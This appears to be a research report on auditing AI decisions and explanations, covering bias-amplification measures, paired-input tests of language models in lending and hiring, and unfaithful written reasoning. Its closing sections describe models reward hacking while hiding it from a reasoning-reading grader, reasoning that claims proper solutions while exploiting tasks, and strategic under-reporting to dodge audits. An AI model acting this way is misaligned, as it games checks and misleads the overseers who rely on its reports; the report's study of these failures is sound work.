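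An auditor who has only the explanations can almost never detect selection. Hinns and colleagues prove that detection is impossible if the model, the search method and the ranking rule could be anything. An auditor can detect selection only if the lender has committed itself to a simple type of model. For instance, if earning more than £50,000 gains approval for women but loses it for men with otherwise identical applications, the model cannot be linear, so a lender that claimed to use a linear model would have contradicted itself.

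These results cover one dataset and mainly one program, so the exact rates will not carry over to other systems. The problem is more general, because many counterfactual methods search only a small part of the possible changes. Hinns and colleagues therefore recommend choosing the procedure in advance instead of trying to detect selection afterwards.

### Testing an explainer before relying on it

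An organisation can combine these methods into a short procedure:

1. Write down what the recipient will take the explanation to mean, such as "correcting this entry would have changed the decision", and choose a test of that claim.
2. Build models with known answers that resemble the real one in their number of inputs, correlations and interactions. Run the explainer on the known formula first and then on a model trained on data from it.
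3. Train the real type of model on shuffled labels and compare the explanations. If they hardly change, investigate before using the explainer. If they do change, continue testing.
4. On the real model, change the inputs that the explanation ranks highest, using values that a real applicant could have. Compare the effect with that of changing randomly chosen inputs, and use at least two different tests.
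5. Repeat the explanations with other seeds, settings and reference data, and record how often the main reasons change.
6. Report the errors separately for each group. Popoola and Sheppard (2026), in *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, cite evidence that explanations can be of lower quality for minorities, which an overall average would hide.
7. Before explaining any real decisions, fix the explainer, settings, seeds, search budget and rule for breaking ties. Keep a record of every run, and give auditors enough access to repeat them and to test the decisions directly.

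## Experiments that measure bias amplification in trained models

To test a trained model for bias amplification, researchers compare how often an outcome occurs with a group in the training labels and in the model's predictions. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2017) did this in *Men Also Like Shopping* using imSitu, a collection of photographs labelled with an activity and the people and objects involved. Men were the cooks in 33% of the training photographs of cooking. Among the new photographs that the model labelled as cooking, it identified the cook as a man in 16%.

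Their measure starts from each gender's share of an activity:

$$b(o,g) = \frac{c(o,g)}{\sum_{g'} c(o,g')}$$

Here $c(o,g)$ is the number of photographs that show activity $o$ done by a person of gender $g$, and the sum covers both genders. An activity is linked to a gender if that gender's share in the training labels exceeds one half. Amplification is the increase in this share from the labels to the predictions. For cooking, women's share rose from 0.67 to 0.84, an amplification of 0.17.

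Amplification averaged 0.050 over 212 activities but varied widely. Men's share of "serving" fell from 40% to 12%, and "tuning" went from 88% men to men only, but fewer than half of the activities showed any amplification. The model predicted both the activity and the role correctly only about 24% of the time. When a model's prediction for a photograph is uncertain, choosing the most likely combination of labels favours the gender that was more common in training, much as an approval threshold rounds a score of 0.6 up to 1.

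Zhao and colleagues found a smaller average amplification, 0.036, for 66 kinds of object in COCO, a collection of everyday scenes. They then made the model label all the test photos together, keeping each gender's share within five percentage points of its training value. This reduced amplification by 40.5% for activities and 47.5% for objects, with almost no loss of accuracy.

### Base rates and direction

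Wang and Russakovsky (2021) showed in *Directional Bias Amplification* that this measure can indicate a reduction when a bias has grown. The table adapts one of their examples to lending.

| | Group 1 | Group 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Would default | 60 | 10 |
| Would repay | 30 | 20 |
| Actual repayment rate | 33% | 67% |
| Repayment rate predicted by the model | 0% | 100% |

The model has widened a 33-point gap to 100 points. But 30 of the 50 people who would repay are in group 1, simply because that group is three times as large, so the 2017 measure counts repayment as linked to group 1. That group's share of predicted repayers falls from 60% to zero, which gives an amplification of −0.6.

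The same error occurred with COCO, which has about 2.5 times as many men as women. Men appear in 56% of the photographs with ovens, so the measure links ovens to men. However, a photograph of a woman is more likely to include an oven than a photograph of a man is. The model exaggerated this link between women and ovens, and the measure gave a score of −0.10.

The measure also combines two kinds of mistake. Men's share of photographs with keyboards rose from 70% in the labels to 83% in the predictions. The model might have been detecting too many keyboards near men, or mistaking women at keyboards for men. Wang and Russakovsky found that it detected keyboards in too few photographs of men (0.20% instead of 0.32%) but labelled too many people at keyboards as men (78% instead of 70%). The error was therefore in recognising gender. The model labelled 75.6% of people as men when the true figure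 was 71.2%. Adjusting only the threshold for predicting gender reduced the measured amplification from 0.040 to 0.001, whereas the 2017 method had reduced it to 0.021.

Their replacement measures each direction separately. For the effect of a person's group on the predicted outcome, written $A \to T$, it is

$$\text{BiasAmp}_{A \to T} = \frac{1}{GK} \sum_{a,\,t} s_{at}\,(\hat{r}_{at} - r_{at})$$

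$$s_{at} = \begin{cases} +1 & \text{if } r_{at} > r_t \\ -1 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The symbols have these meanings:

- $G$ is the number of groups and $K$ the number of outcomes, and the sum covers every pair of a group $a$ and an outcome $t$.
- $r_{at}$ is the share of group $a$ for whom outcome $t$ is true, and $\hat{r}_{at}$ is the share for whom the model predicts it.
- $r_t$ is the share of all people, whatever their group, for whom outcome $t$ is true.
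- $s_{at}$ is therefore +1 if the outcome is more common in the group than among people overall, and −1 if it is not.

In the lending table, 50 of the 120 applicants (42%) would repay. The rate is lower than this in group 1 (33%), so $s$ is −1 for that group, and higher in group 2 (67%), so $s$ is +1. The predicted rate is 0.33 too low in group 1 and 0.33 too high in group 2. The formula multiplies each error by $s$, adds the results, and divides by 2 (two groups times one outcome), which gives +0.33. The gap between the groups widened by 67 points, and the result is half of that because the formula averages over the groups.

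The formula for the opposite direction, $T \to A$, compares the predicted and actual shares of each group among people with a given outcome. This score matters only when a model predicts group membership, as the voter-file software does. To check that the two scores separate the two effects, Wang and Russakovsky trained models on photographs with the people partly or fully masked. As the masks hid more, the $A \to T$ score fell from 0.001 to −0.005 because the images contained fewer cues to a person's gender. The $T \to A$ score rose from 0.027 to 0.049 because the model had to predict gender from the surroundings. The older measure also rose, which could be misread as a sign that masking people made the model more biased.

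A model that makes no errors has zero bias amplification. Real models can't always reach zero, since Leino and colleagues showed that even the most accurate possible classifier may amplify bias when its inputs only weakly predict the outcome.

### Why balancing the training data is not enough

The directional score can miss amplification when the training data are balanced. For example, a dataset might contain 100 women and 100 men, with half of each group labelled as cooking, and a model might predict cooking for 60 of the women and 40 of the men. In the labels, cooking is no more common in either group than overall, so $s$ is −1 for both. The women contribute −0.10 and the men +0.10, so the score is zero. Subtracting the gap between the groups in the labels from the gap in the predictions would detect the amplification, since the gap grows from zero to 20 percentage points.

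Such gaps can arise from unlabelled details. *Balanced Datasets Are Not Enough* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of children in the background. If children appear in many cooking scenes, a model may learn to treat them as a sign of cooking. Since children also appear more often with women, the model will over-predict cooking for women even if equal numbers of men and women cook in the training set.

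The researchers measured bias amplification through *leakage*, the accuracy with which a second model, called the attacker, can guess a person's gender. The attacker guesses first from the correct labels and then from the main model's outputs. Because a model's errors change how much its outputs reveal about gender, the researchers added random errors to the correct labels until they were as inaccurate as the model's outputs. Amplification is the attacker's accuracy on the model's outputs minus its accuracy on these degraded labels. With equal numbers of men and women, random guessing is 50% accurate.

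| Training data | Leakage from labels | Leakage from degraded labels | Leakage from model outputs | Amplification (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| imSitu, original | 68.3% | 56.5% | 76.9% | 20.5 |
| imSitu, balanced | 54.0% | 53.2% | 74.8% | 21.6 |
| COCO, original | 67.7% | 60.5% | 70.5% | 9.9 |
| COCO, balanced | 53.2% | 52.9% | 63.2% | 10.4 |

Balancing removed most of the gender information from the labels but did not reduce the amplification. The comparison probably overstates the problem, though, because the attacker received yes-or-no labels in one case and the model's numerical scores in the other. Such scores can reveal gender even when the final predictions are the same for men and women. Training the main model to make gender harder for a second model to detect worked better. It reduced amplification by 53% to 67% and lowered accuracy by 1.2 to 2.2 points.

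Leakage doesn't show whether gender affected the predicted activity or the reverse, and it depends on how good the attacker is. Tokas, Nair and Kerner (2024), in *Making Bias Amplification in Balanced Datasets Directional and Interpretable*, propose a version with a direction. For $A \to T$, one attacker predicts the true outcome from a person's group, with success $\Psi_D$, and another predicts the model's output from the group, with success $\Psi_M$. The score is

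$$\text{DPA}_{A \to T} = \frac{\Psi_M - \Psi_D}{\Psi_M + \Psi_D}.$$

In the balanced cooking example, predicting from someone's gender is 50% accurate for the true labels and 60% accurate for the model's predictions, so the score is $0.1/1.1 = 0.09$ instead of zero. Dividing by the sum also makes the score less sensitive to the choice of attacker. However, the score measures only how predictable the outputs are, not which group they favour. If the labels favoured women by 60 to 40 and the predictions favoured men by the same margin, both accuracies would be 60% and the score would be zero.

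### Planting a known bias

None of these datasets lets a researcher vary the bias while keeping everything else the same, so Hall and colleagues created a bias they could control. They took standard collections of small images, randomly divided the object types into a "positive" and a "negative" class, and inverted some of the images. The inverted and normal images were the two groups. At one setting, they inverted 20% of the positive images and 80% of the negative ones, so a model could guess the class correctly 80% of the time from the inversion alone. They scored the trained networks with the directional measure and averaged most results over 20 repetitions.

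Networks did not amplify bias when inversion carried no information about the class. They consistently amplified it at intermediate levels of planted bias, and amplification generally grew with the planted bias until that bias was nearly complete and left little to amplify.

**Model capacity.** Amplification was lowest in models of intermediate capacity, whether the researchers varied the number of layers, their width or the penalty on large weights. They suggest that a small network relies on inversion because it is easy to detect, whereas a large one can learn both the object and the inversion, and uses the inversion to become more confident. In the theory of Subramonian and colleagues, intermediate settings are also best in some cases, but that theory concerns gaps in error rather than in predictions.

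Different models had the highest accuracy and the lowest bias amplification. Accuracy kept rising with the number and width of layers, and the penalty that minimised amplification was almost three times as strong as the one that maximised accuracy. A developer who tunes a model for accuracy alone may therefore accept more amplification than necessary. To tune for low amplification as well, the developer needs to know which group each person belongs to.

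Enlarging the training set beyond a certain size reduced amplification. Very small training sets also produced less amplification, probably because the networks learned accidental patterns instead of the planted one. A low amplification score may therefore mean only that a model has learned very little.

Amplification was strongest early in training, when the networks had learned to detect inversion but not yet the objects. It then declined, but rose slightly towards the end. When Hall and colleagues instead made inversion the class and the object the group, the networks dampened the bias early in training.

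This reversal suggests that amplification depends on whether the group is easier to recognise than the class being predicted. The researchers tested the idea by blending two photographs, one showing the group and the other the class. Networks dampened the bias when the group photograph was faint and amplified it when that photograph was prominent. Lending may often resemble the second case, since a postcode can reveal ethnicity more reliably than an application reveals future repayment. But the experiments covered only images with two classes and two groups, so they don't show how strong the effect would be in a lender's tabular data.

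### Baselines, repeated runs and group labels

With planted bias the baseline is known exactly, but elsewhere someone has to choose it. Wang and Russakovsky asked a language model to fill in blanks in sentences that paired occupations with pronouns. They scored the same outputs against three baselines, in the direction from occupation to pronoun:

| Baseline | Amplification |
|---|---|
| "He" and "she" equally common in every occupation | +0.137 |
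| Pronouns as they occur with occupations in Wikipedia | +0.037 |
| US labour statistics | −0.125 |

Whether the model counts as amplifying, nearly preserving or reducing bias therefore depends on what the tester thinks its outputs should match. Wang and Russakovsky also tested COMPAS, a US tool that predicts reoffending. It showed almost no amplification at nearly any threshold, yet its false positive rates differed widely between two racial groups.

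A baseline from the training data can be misleading if the test data comes from a different population. *Multi-Attribute Bias Mitigation via Representation Learning* (Dwivedi, Kumar and Kurmi, 2025) reports that existing measures fail in this situation and when some subgroups are much smaller than others. It proposes a measure that separates the model's contribution from the change in population. A lender that opens in a new region would need this kind of measure, because the gap in approvals between groups could change even if the model did not.

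Training the same model twice can also give different results. Wang and Russakovsky trained three image classifier designs five times each on photographs of faces. The designs ranked consistently on precision, but their ranges for amplification overlapped too much to tell which was fairer. They also surveyed 48 recent papers on fairness and found that 25 reported a fairness measure without indicating its uncertainty. Subramonian and colleagues, by contrast, checked their theory over 25 random seeds.

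Group labels are another source of error. Zhao and colleagues took the gender labels for COCO from captions, keeping a photograph only if its captions mentioned a man or a woman but not both. These labels reflect how the caption writers perceived the people. If such labels are wrong at random for 10% of people in two equally large groups, every measured gap between the groups shrinks by a fifth, so a true amplification of 10 points appears as 8. Errors that depend on the scene are harder to correct. If caption writers more readily write "woman" when they see a kitchen, their bias becomes part of the baseline.

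### Scoring the answers of English learners

*BRIDGE the Gap* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) studies automated scoring of short written answers from a California science test for 13- and 14-year-olds. Human raters had scored each answer 0, 1 or 2. About 14% of the answers came from students still learning English. Few of these students got the top score, so the training data contain few examples of correct answers in a learner's phrasing.

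The researchers chose five questions with roughly 200,000 answers each. They trained the language model BERT on only 1% of the training answers, about 1,400 per question, to simulate conditions for the many questions with scarce data. They kept the full test sets, which contained hundreds of high-scoring learners. For each question, they calculated the gap between the two groups' rates of top scores, once using the human raters' scores and once using the model's, and compared the two gaps.

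The model widened the gap on all five questions, by 0.7 to 1.6 percentage points, or 3.4% to 9.0% of the original gap. The effect was statistically significant for each question over ten training runs. However, a single run could fail to show it, since on one question the average increase and the standard deviation across runs were both 0.7 points.

The study also splits the amplification into types of error. Let FP be the share of a group whom the model wrongly gives the top score, and FN the share from whom it wrongly withholds it. For learners (L) and other students (O),

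$$\text{amplification} = (\text{FP}_O - \text{FP}_L) + (\text{FN}_L - \text{FN}_O).$$

For example, if the model wrongly promotes 3% of other students and 1% of learners, and wrongly demotes 2% of both, the gap widens by 2 points. Giving other students more undeserved top scores is enough to widen the gap, even if the model doesn't treat high-scoring learners more harshly.

If a scarcity of good answers from learners causes amplification, adding such answers should reduce it. Wang and colleagues had GPT-4o, a large language model, rewrite other students' correct answers in the style of learners, and added 20 of these to each training set. Amplification fell on four of the five questions, in one case from 1.0 points to slightly below zero, but rose from 1.6 to 1.7 on the fifth. Adding 20 real answers by high-scoring learners had similarly mixed results. Scarcity is therefore a plausible cause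 but probably not the only one.

The researchers deliberately used small training sets, so a scoring system trained on all the available answers might amplify bias less. They also merged seven levels of English proficiency into two groups, which makes the group labels coarse. The baseline is the human scores, so if the raters undervalued learners' phrasing, the measure would count their biased scores as correct.

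### A clinical model compared with its own records

Language models that produce words instead of scores need a different comparison. *A Computational Audit of Demographic Association Encoding in ClinicalBERT Language Predictions* (Soetan, 2026) examined a model trained on notes from a US hospital. The audit inserted descriptions such as "Black female" or "White male" into 98 sentences from such notes and recorded the probability the model gave to words such as "refused" and "agitated". It then compared the differences in probability between groups with how often each word occurs in notes about each group.

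The word "refused" occurs about twice as often in notes on Black patients as in notes on white patients (15.4 versus 7.8 times per 10,000 words), yet the model gave it a lower probability for Black women than for white men. The audit counts such contradictions as bias amplification and finds them in 21 of 32 significant results (66%). Under the definition used here they are reversals, because the model's difference is in the opposite direction from the difference in the data.

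The figure is unreliable even as a count of reversals. The audit's tables list only 17 significant results, not 32, and its appendix contradicts its main table on word frequencies. For "compliance", the appendix gives a higher rate for white patients, while the main table gives a higher rate for Black patients. The baseline also seems to come from very little text. Every frequency for Hispanic patients is a multiple of about 4.17 per 10,000, as would result from one, two or three occurrences in about 2,400 words. The audit shows that changing a patient's described race or sex can change the model's word probabilities, but not that training amplified a bias in the notes.

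### Ten generative models compared with survey data

A model that writes whole descriptions of people can distort more than the final outcome. For example, it may exaggerate how income differs between groups and then how income affects health. *Causal Bias Detection in Generative Artificial Intelligence* (Plečko, 2026) extends the earlier causal work on thresholds to such models, using three large US surveys on marijuana use, diabetes and pay. The first two compare white people with Black and Hispanic people, and the third compares men with women.

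The method divides each real disparity into three parts. For marijuana use, the *direct effect* is the difference that remains between people of the same age, sex, education and income. The *indirect effect* passes through education and income, and the *spurious effect* comes from differences in age and sex between the groups. The language model then replaces the survey data in stages, supplying first only the outcome for real people, then their education and income as well, and finally everything about them. In one version, the model writes a short story about a person of a given race, sex and age, and a second language model extracts the details.

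Each model has 27 comparisons, covering three effects at three stages for three surveys. An effect with the same sign as in the survey counts as amplified if it is larger and dampened if it is smaller. If the sign changes, the effect counts as reversed.

| Model | Amplified | Dampened | Reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek 7B | 15% | 56% | 30% |
| DeepSeek-R1 32B | 30% | 59% | 11% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 41% | 33% | 26% |
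| Gemma 3 27B | 44% | 30% | 26% |
| Llama 3 8B | 41% | 44% | 15% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 44% | 44% | 11% |
| Ministral 3 8B | 37% | 56% | 7% |
| Phi-4 | 22% | 56% | 22% |
| Qwen 3.5 9B | 44% | 48% | 7% |
| Qwen 3.5 27B | 15% | 41% | 44% |

Amplification accounted for 15% to 44% of the effects, depending on the model. The other effects may still be harmful. In the survey, the direct effect made marijuana use 3.8 percentage points lower among Black and Hispanic people than among white people. When Gemma 3 27B supplied the values for education, income and marijuana use, the direct effect made marijuana use 4.3 points higher among Black and Hispanic people. A test for amplification alone would not have counted this stereotype.

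The percentages are less exact than they look. They match fractions of all 27 effects, including a few that favour the protected group, although Plečko describes them as covering effects that disadvantage it. The categories also don't account for statistical uncertainty. For example, the indirect effect on marijuana use was 0.2 points in the survey, with a margin of error of 0.7, and −0.4 in Gemma. This counts as a reversal even though neither number differs clearly from zero.

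The baseline is the US population rather than the models' training text, so a model that faithfully reproduces an exaggerated difference in that text could appear to amplify bias. The division into effects is valid only if the causal diagram is correct, as in the earlier causal work. A model that writes stereotyped stories may still treat two matched job or loan applications alike, and only paired tests can check this.

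Models from the same developer were no more alike in their distortions than models from different developers. The most similar pair, Llama 3 8B and Ministral 3 8B, came from different developers, while the two Gemma models differed more than many unrelated pairs. With only ten models, the comparison could have missed a modest similarity between models from the same developer. Even so, an organisation that replaces a model with a larger one from the same developer has little reason to assume that the old test results still apply.

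## Tests of language models that decide and give reasons

A *paired-input test* checks whether a language model treats two matched applicants alike. The tester writes two versions of an application that differ in one attribute, such as the applicant's religion, and compares the model's decisions. The tester then checks whether the model's written reasoning mentions that attribute. If changing the stated religion regularly turns refusals into approvals, but the reasoning discusses only income and debt, the reasoning is unfaithful because it leaves out something the decisions depend on.

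This test compares a model's decisions on two versions of a case that differ only in a detail that should not matter. Evaluators don't need to know the correct decision, because it should be the same for both versions. Economists had long used this design to test human employers, sending out matched résumés under different names. Turpin, Michael and colleagues applied it to written reasoning in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023). They gave models a series of example questions in which the right answer was always option A. The models became more likely to choose A on new questions, and they justified the choice in their written reasoning without mentioning the pattern. Later studies replaced these artificial cues with details that appear in real applications.

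### Searching for factors nobody suspected

A tester who chooses in advance which attributes to test can find only the biases they thought of. *Biases in the Blind Spot* describes an automated search for *unverbalized biases*, factors that systematically shift a model's decisions but are not cited in its written reasoning. The researchers tested seven models from 2025 on three tasks: choosing whom to interview from 1,336 résumés, deciding 2,500 synthetic loan applications, and deciding 1,500 synthetic university applications.

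The search has five steps:

1. A language model reads 30 applications and proposes attributes that might affect the decision. It does not see the tested model's answers.
2. The tested model decides the original applications. The search drops any attribute that the model already cites as a reason in more than 30% of its answers.
3. For each remaining attribute, a second language model writes two versions of every application, one that adds or strengthens the attribute and one that removes or reverses it. Another model looks for unintended differences between the versions. This check removed 42% of the proposed attributes.
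4. The tested model decides both versions and explains each decision. The search drops an attribute if the explanations cite it in more than 30% of the cases where the two decisions differ.
5. A statistical test checks whether the differing decisions favour one version.

The test in the last step is *McNemar's test*, which ignores every pair that received the same decision twice. If $n_+$ is the number of pairs in which the model approved only the version with the attribute, and $n_-$ is the number in which it approved only the other version, the test statistic is

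$$\chi^2 = \frac{(n_+ - n_-)^2}{n_+ + n_-}.$$

If the attribute made no difference, accidental flips would go in each direction about equally often. Suppose 200 of 2,000 pairs flip, 130 in favour of the attribute and 70 against it. The statistic is 18, and chance alone would produce an imbalance at least this large about twice in 100,000 tests. The attribute raised the approval rate by 60 in 2,000, or 3 percentage points.

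A search that tests many attributes will find some that only seem to matter. With 100 irrelevant attributes and the usual 5% significance level, about five would appear significant by chance. The researchers therefore divide the 5% by the number of attributes tested, a method called the Bonferroni correction. A split of 115 flips in one direction and 85 in the other would count as significant in a single test, but not in a search through 100 attributes. The researchers also examine the applications in batches, with stricter thresholds for the early ones, so they can stop early without producing more false alarms.

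To check the whole procedure, the researchers planted biases in one model through its instructions. The procedure detected 34 of the 40 biases that the model was told to hide, and it correctly excluded all 40 that the model was told to state openly.

### What the decisions depended on

In one loan test, the two versions differed only in a sentence about the applicant's religious affiliation. Claude Sonnet 4, a model from Anthropic, approved minority-religion applicants 3.7 percentage points more often. Religion was cited in its reasoning in 12.4% of the cases where the decision flipped. In one of these cases, the applicant's debt-to-income ratio was described as an insurmountable problem in one version and as outweighed by creditworthiness in the other.

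The table shows this result and four others.

| Version favoured | Task | Model | Rise in approval rate (points) | Flips in which the reasoning cited the attribute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minority religion | Loans | Claude Sonnet 4 | 3.7 | 12.4% |
| Minority ethnicity | Loans | Claude Sonnet 4 | 6.0 | 1.7% |
| Formal writing | Loans | Gemma 3 27B | 4.4 | 2.4% |
| Female applicant | University admission | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 4.3 | 10.9% |
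| Spanish language skills | Hiring | QwQ-32B | 4.0 | 11.8% |

Every gender effect the search reported favoured women, and every effect of race or ethnicity favoured the minority-associated group. In hiring, five of the seven models favoured women, and five favoured applicants with names or other details associated with Black people. Some of the other factors may be legitimate. Spanish, for example, could be useful in a job even if the advertisement does not ask for it, so a person still has to judge whether a factor is improper.

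A reader who saw only one explanation would rarely have become suspicious. In one pair of applications, the applicant was a janitor with a stated income of $156,564. When the application described him as Caucasian, the model's reasoning described the income as implausible for a janitor and raised the possibility of fraud. When it described him as African American, the reasoning treated the same income as a strength.

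The same case shows a weakness of synthetic data. The janitor asked for $115,486 to buy a motorcycle, which few real applicants would do. The editing model also produced unlikely combinations, such as a Hindu applicant named Miguel Garcia. Models may respond differently to more ordinary applications.

The mention rates are harder to interpret than the approval rates, because the attribute does not cause every flip. The models' answers were partly random, so a borderline application could get two different decisions by chance. In the invented example above, 70 flips in each direction could be random, leaving 60 caused by the attribute. If the reasoning mentioned the attribute in 24 of the 200 flips, the mention rate would be 12%. But if all 24 were among those 60, the rate for the 60 would be 40%, which is above the search's threshold. The researchers collected only one response to each version,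 and several would have shown which applications were borderline.

The sizes of the effects are also uncertain. The researchers reported 52 effects, averaging 3.4 points, and 17 of them have 95% confidence intervals that include zero, even though all 52 passed a strict significance test. This is probably because the researchers calculated the intervals with a method for two unrelated samples, which ignores the pairing and makes the intervals too wide. The evidence that the effects exist is therefore stronger than the evidence about their size. The researchers call the sizes lower bounds because their strict thresholds miss weaker effects, but strict thresholds also select effects that happened to come out large, which would make the reported sizes too high. The 52 effects are not all separate biases, since the hiring results include six overlapping tests of gender, some of which changed pronouns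 and others first names.

The search can find few unverbalized biases in a model that still treats people unequally. It found none in Grok 4.1 Fast, from the US company xAI, for university admissions, but mainly because Grok's reasoning mentioned demographic details so often that the search dropped most of the attributes. Grok's reasoning mentioned one attribute related to race in 67.5% of ordinary answers, compared with 6% for GPT-4.1. The search counts an attribute as mentioned even when the reasoning dismisses it as irrelevant, so it would not detect the bias of a model that regularly denied using race while favouring one race.

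### Adding the details of a real hiring process

A model can pass a simple paired-input test and still be biased in use. Earlier researchers had found that a plain instruction not to discriminate was enough to remove bias in such tests. Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, repeated the tests and also found gaps between groups close to zero. They then kept the instruction and added details an employer might include, such as the job's location, the company's name and a description of the company's culture taken from its public careers page.

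With these details, the gap in interview rates between Black and white candidates rose from 2 to 11 percentage points in Mistral Small 24B, an openly available model. A description of Meta produced gaps of 6 to 9 points in three leading commercial models that answered only yes or no. The gap disappeared when the models had to reason before answering, but it returned when the prompt also told them to accept only candidates in the top 10%. Testing a model without the employer's own prompt may therefore give the wrong result.

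Whenever the added details produced a bias, it favoured Black over white candidates and women over men. Karvonen and Marks suspected that Meta's statements about diversity caused the bias, so they deleted them and ran the test again. The bias was similar in size.

The researchers also searched the written reasoning for any mention of race or gender. In one test, Claude 4 Sonnet offered interviews to Black and female candidates 10 to 11 percentage points more often, and its decision flipped for 63 résumés. None of the explanations for these flips acknowledged a demographic factor. Accidental flips matter less here than in the loan tests, because if no explanation mentioned race or gender, then neither did the explanations for the flips that race or gender caused.

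Language models can still favour one group of candidates when résumés carry no names. Karvonen and Marks added an alumni group membership to anonymous résumés, from either a historically Black university or a comparable, mostly white one. The models favoured candidates from the historically Black universities. A university can also suggest prestige or a region, so this result alone does not show that the models were responding to race.

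Their next experiment gives stronger evidence. A language model represents text internally as long lists of numbers, called activations. Karvonen and Marks averaged the activations for texts about Black people and for texts about white people, and used the difference to find a direction $u$ that corresponds to race. While the model read a résumé, they moved its activations $v$ to the midpoint $b$ between the two groups along that direction:

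$$v' = v - (v \cdot u - b)\,u$$

If the midpoint is 2 and a résumé's activations lie at 5 along the race direction, the formula moves them back by 3 and leaves everything else unchanged. Karvonen and Marks did the same for gender. The remaining bias was usually below 1 point and always below 2.5 points. The race direction came from a separate set of synthetic texts, yet adjusting the activations along it also reduced the effect of the universities, which suggests that this effect depended partly on race.

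The correction lowered scores on a general knowledge test by 0.1 to 3.7 points, depending on the model. It also requires access to the model's activations, which employers using a commercial model usually do not have. The experiments left out detailed job descriptions and compared only two racial groups and two genders.

### Résumés without names

In *Small Changes, Big Impact*, Tan, Khoo and colleagues (2026) studied anonymous résumés more systematically, using job advertisements from Singapore. They had a language model write one neutral résumé for each of 100 jobs. They then added languages, activities, volunteering and hobbies that people in Singapore associate with Chinese, Malay, Indian or Caucasian men or women. They made five versions of each résumé for each of the eight groups, for a total of 4,000 altered résumés with the same qualifications as the neutral ones.

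Tan and colleagues tested 18 models, most of which could probably have identified the ethnic and gender groups with little difficulty. The models asked to guess ethnicity had F1 scores of at least 0.925, and those asked to guess gender scored at least 0.911, where 1 is perfect accuracy. The researchers then removed details one kind at a time and tested Gemini 3 Flash to see which ones it relied on. It could still identify ethnicity when languages were the only clue left, but removing those too reduced its score from about 0.97 to 0.13. Its guesses about gender depended mainly on activities and hobbies. A hiring system that deletes names but keeps languages, activities and hobbies therefore still contains proxies for ethnicity and gender.

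The models then made hiring decisions by comparing each altered résumé with the neutral version in one test and scoring every résumé from 1 to 100 in another. Résumés associated with Chinese and Caucasian candidates generally ranked highest, and those associated with Malay and Indian candidates ranked lowest. Chinese men ranked first most often.

Some of these details could matter for a job. A robotics club may suggest technical interest, and Mandarin may be useful in Singapore even where the advertisement does not require it. Tan and colleagues excluded jobs with language requirements and found similar rankings in occupations dominated by men, by women and by neither. When language was the only difference, the Chinese-associated version won most often in all four models they tested. The robotics club therefore cannot be the whole explanation, but the models may still have treated Mandarin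 as a useful skill.

The direction of the bias also differs from the earlier results, in which the models favoured minority groups. The cause is unclear because the studies differed in country, models, prompts and groups. Indirect cues alone do not explain the difference, because models also favoured Black candidates in Karvonen and Marks's experiment when university names indirectly signalled race. An employer cannot assume that a bias found in one country will have the same direction in another.

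Tan and colleagues repeated both tests but asked for a two- or three-sentence rationale before the decision. They measured disparity as the gap between the best- and worst-performing groups.

| Test | Gap without rationale (points) | Gap with rationale (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Share of comparisons won against the neutral résumé | 6.5 | 7.2 |
| Share of jobs in which the group reached the top score | 6.3 | 7.2 |

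The average gap grew slightly in both tests, but it shrank in some models and grew in others. None of the statistical tests for a consistent direction was significant. The results do not show that asking for a rationale makes decisions less fair, but they give an employer no reason to rely on it to make decisions fairer. Karvonen and Marks saw a benefit from written reasoning, but one extra instruction removed it.

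### When training penalises the reasons

Training can make a model's written reasoning less faithful. In *reinforcement learning*, a model attempts a task, a grader scores the attempt, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. Sometimes a model finds a shortcut that earns a high score without doing the task properly, which researchers call *reward hacking*. If the grader reads the model's reasoning and lowers the score whenever it mentions taking a shortcut, the model can avoid the penalty equally well by no longer taking shortcuts or by taking them without mentioning them.

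Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), describes a training run in which the grader could see the model's written reasoning. During training, terms related to reward hacking became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, while features of the solutions that indicate hacking became 26% more common. Someone who checked only the reasoning could have thought the model was improving. The share of hacks that the reasoning did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

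If the number of hacks also rose by 26%, then for every 100 hacks at the start there were 126 at the end, and the number left unmentioned rose from about 11 to about 46. In a comparable run where the grader could not see the reasoning, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant, which suggests that the penalty caused the decline. This was one small run, separate from any production model, and it did not involve decisions about people. But if a developer lowered a hiring model's score whenever its reasoning mentioned race, the mentions might likewise disappear while the effect of race on its decisions stayed the same.

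Training can also produce unfaithful reasoning without penalising particular words. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* reports experiments with a KL penalty, a common training term that discourages a model from drifting far from its original behaviour. With this penalty, the model learned to exploit its tasks while its reasoning described solving them properly. This may be because ordinary problem-solving text resembles what the original model would have written, so it incurs a smaller penalty than openly describing the exploit.

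### Choosing which reasons to check

An auditor with limited time might ask a model which factors influenced its decision and then test only those. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *How the Audit Rule Shapes Faithful Factor Explanations in LLMs*, show that this rewards omission. In their setup, the model gives each factor an importance $p$ between 0 and 1. The true importance $\Delta$ is the probability that replacing the factor changes the decision. The auditor estimates it by making $n$ replacements and counting the changes, then penalises the model by the squared difference between its report and the estimate. The expected penalty for a factor that the auditor checks is

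$$(p-\Delta)^2 + \frac{\Delta(1-\Delta)}{n}.$$

The first term is zero if the report is accurate. The second term comes from the auditor's sampling error, so even an accurate report usually receives some penalty. Suppose a hiring decision depends on two factors, each with a true importance of 0.9, and the auditor checks one of them with three replacements. An accurate report has an expected penalty of 0.03. If the auditor chooses what to check in proportion to the reported importance, a model that reports zero for both factors is not checked and receives no penalty.

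Zhang and colleagues correct this by reserving some checks for factors chosen without regard to the report. If the auditor reserves 10% of checks in this way, a model that reports zero for every factor has a 10% chance of being checked and an expected penalty of 0.84 if it is. Its overall expected penalty is 0.084, which is higher than the 0.03 for an accurate report. The share of checks that must be reserved depends on the factors. If both had a true importance of 0.5, the sampling error would be larger, and by the same calculation more than 25% of checks would have to be independent of the report. Rewarding the model for each factor it names does not work, because the model then gains by naming factors that had no influence.

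To see how large the effect could be, Zhang and colleagues simulated an agent that always chose the report with the best expected score. They used importance estimates for five models on 800 test questions, some about social bias. When the agent's report determined the checks, it reported zero for 36.9% of the factors. Reserving 10% of the checks restored accurate reporting for about 98%.

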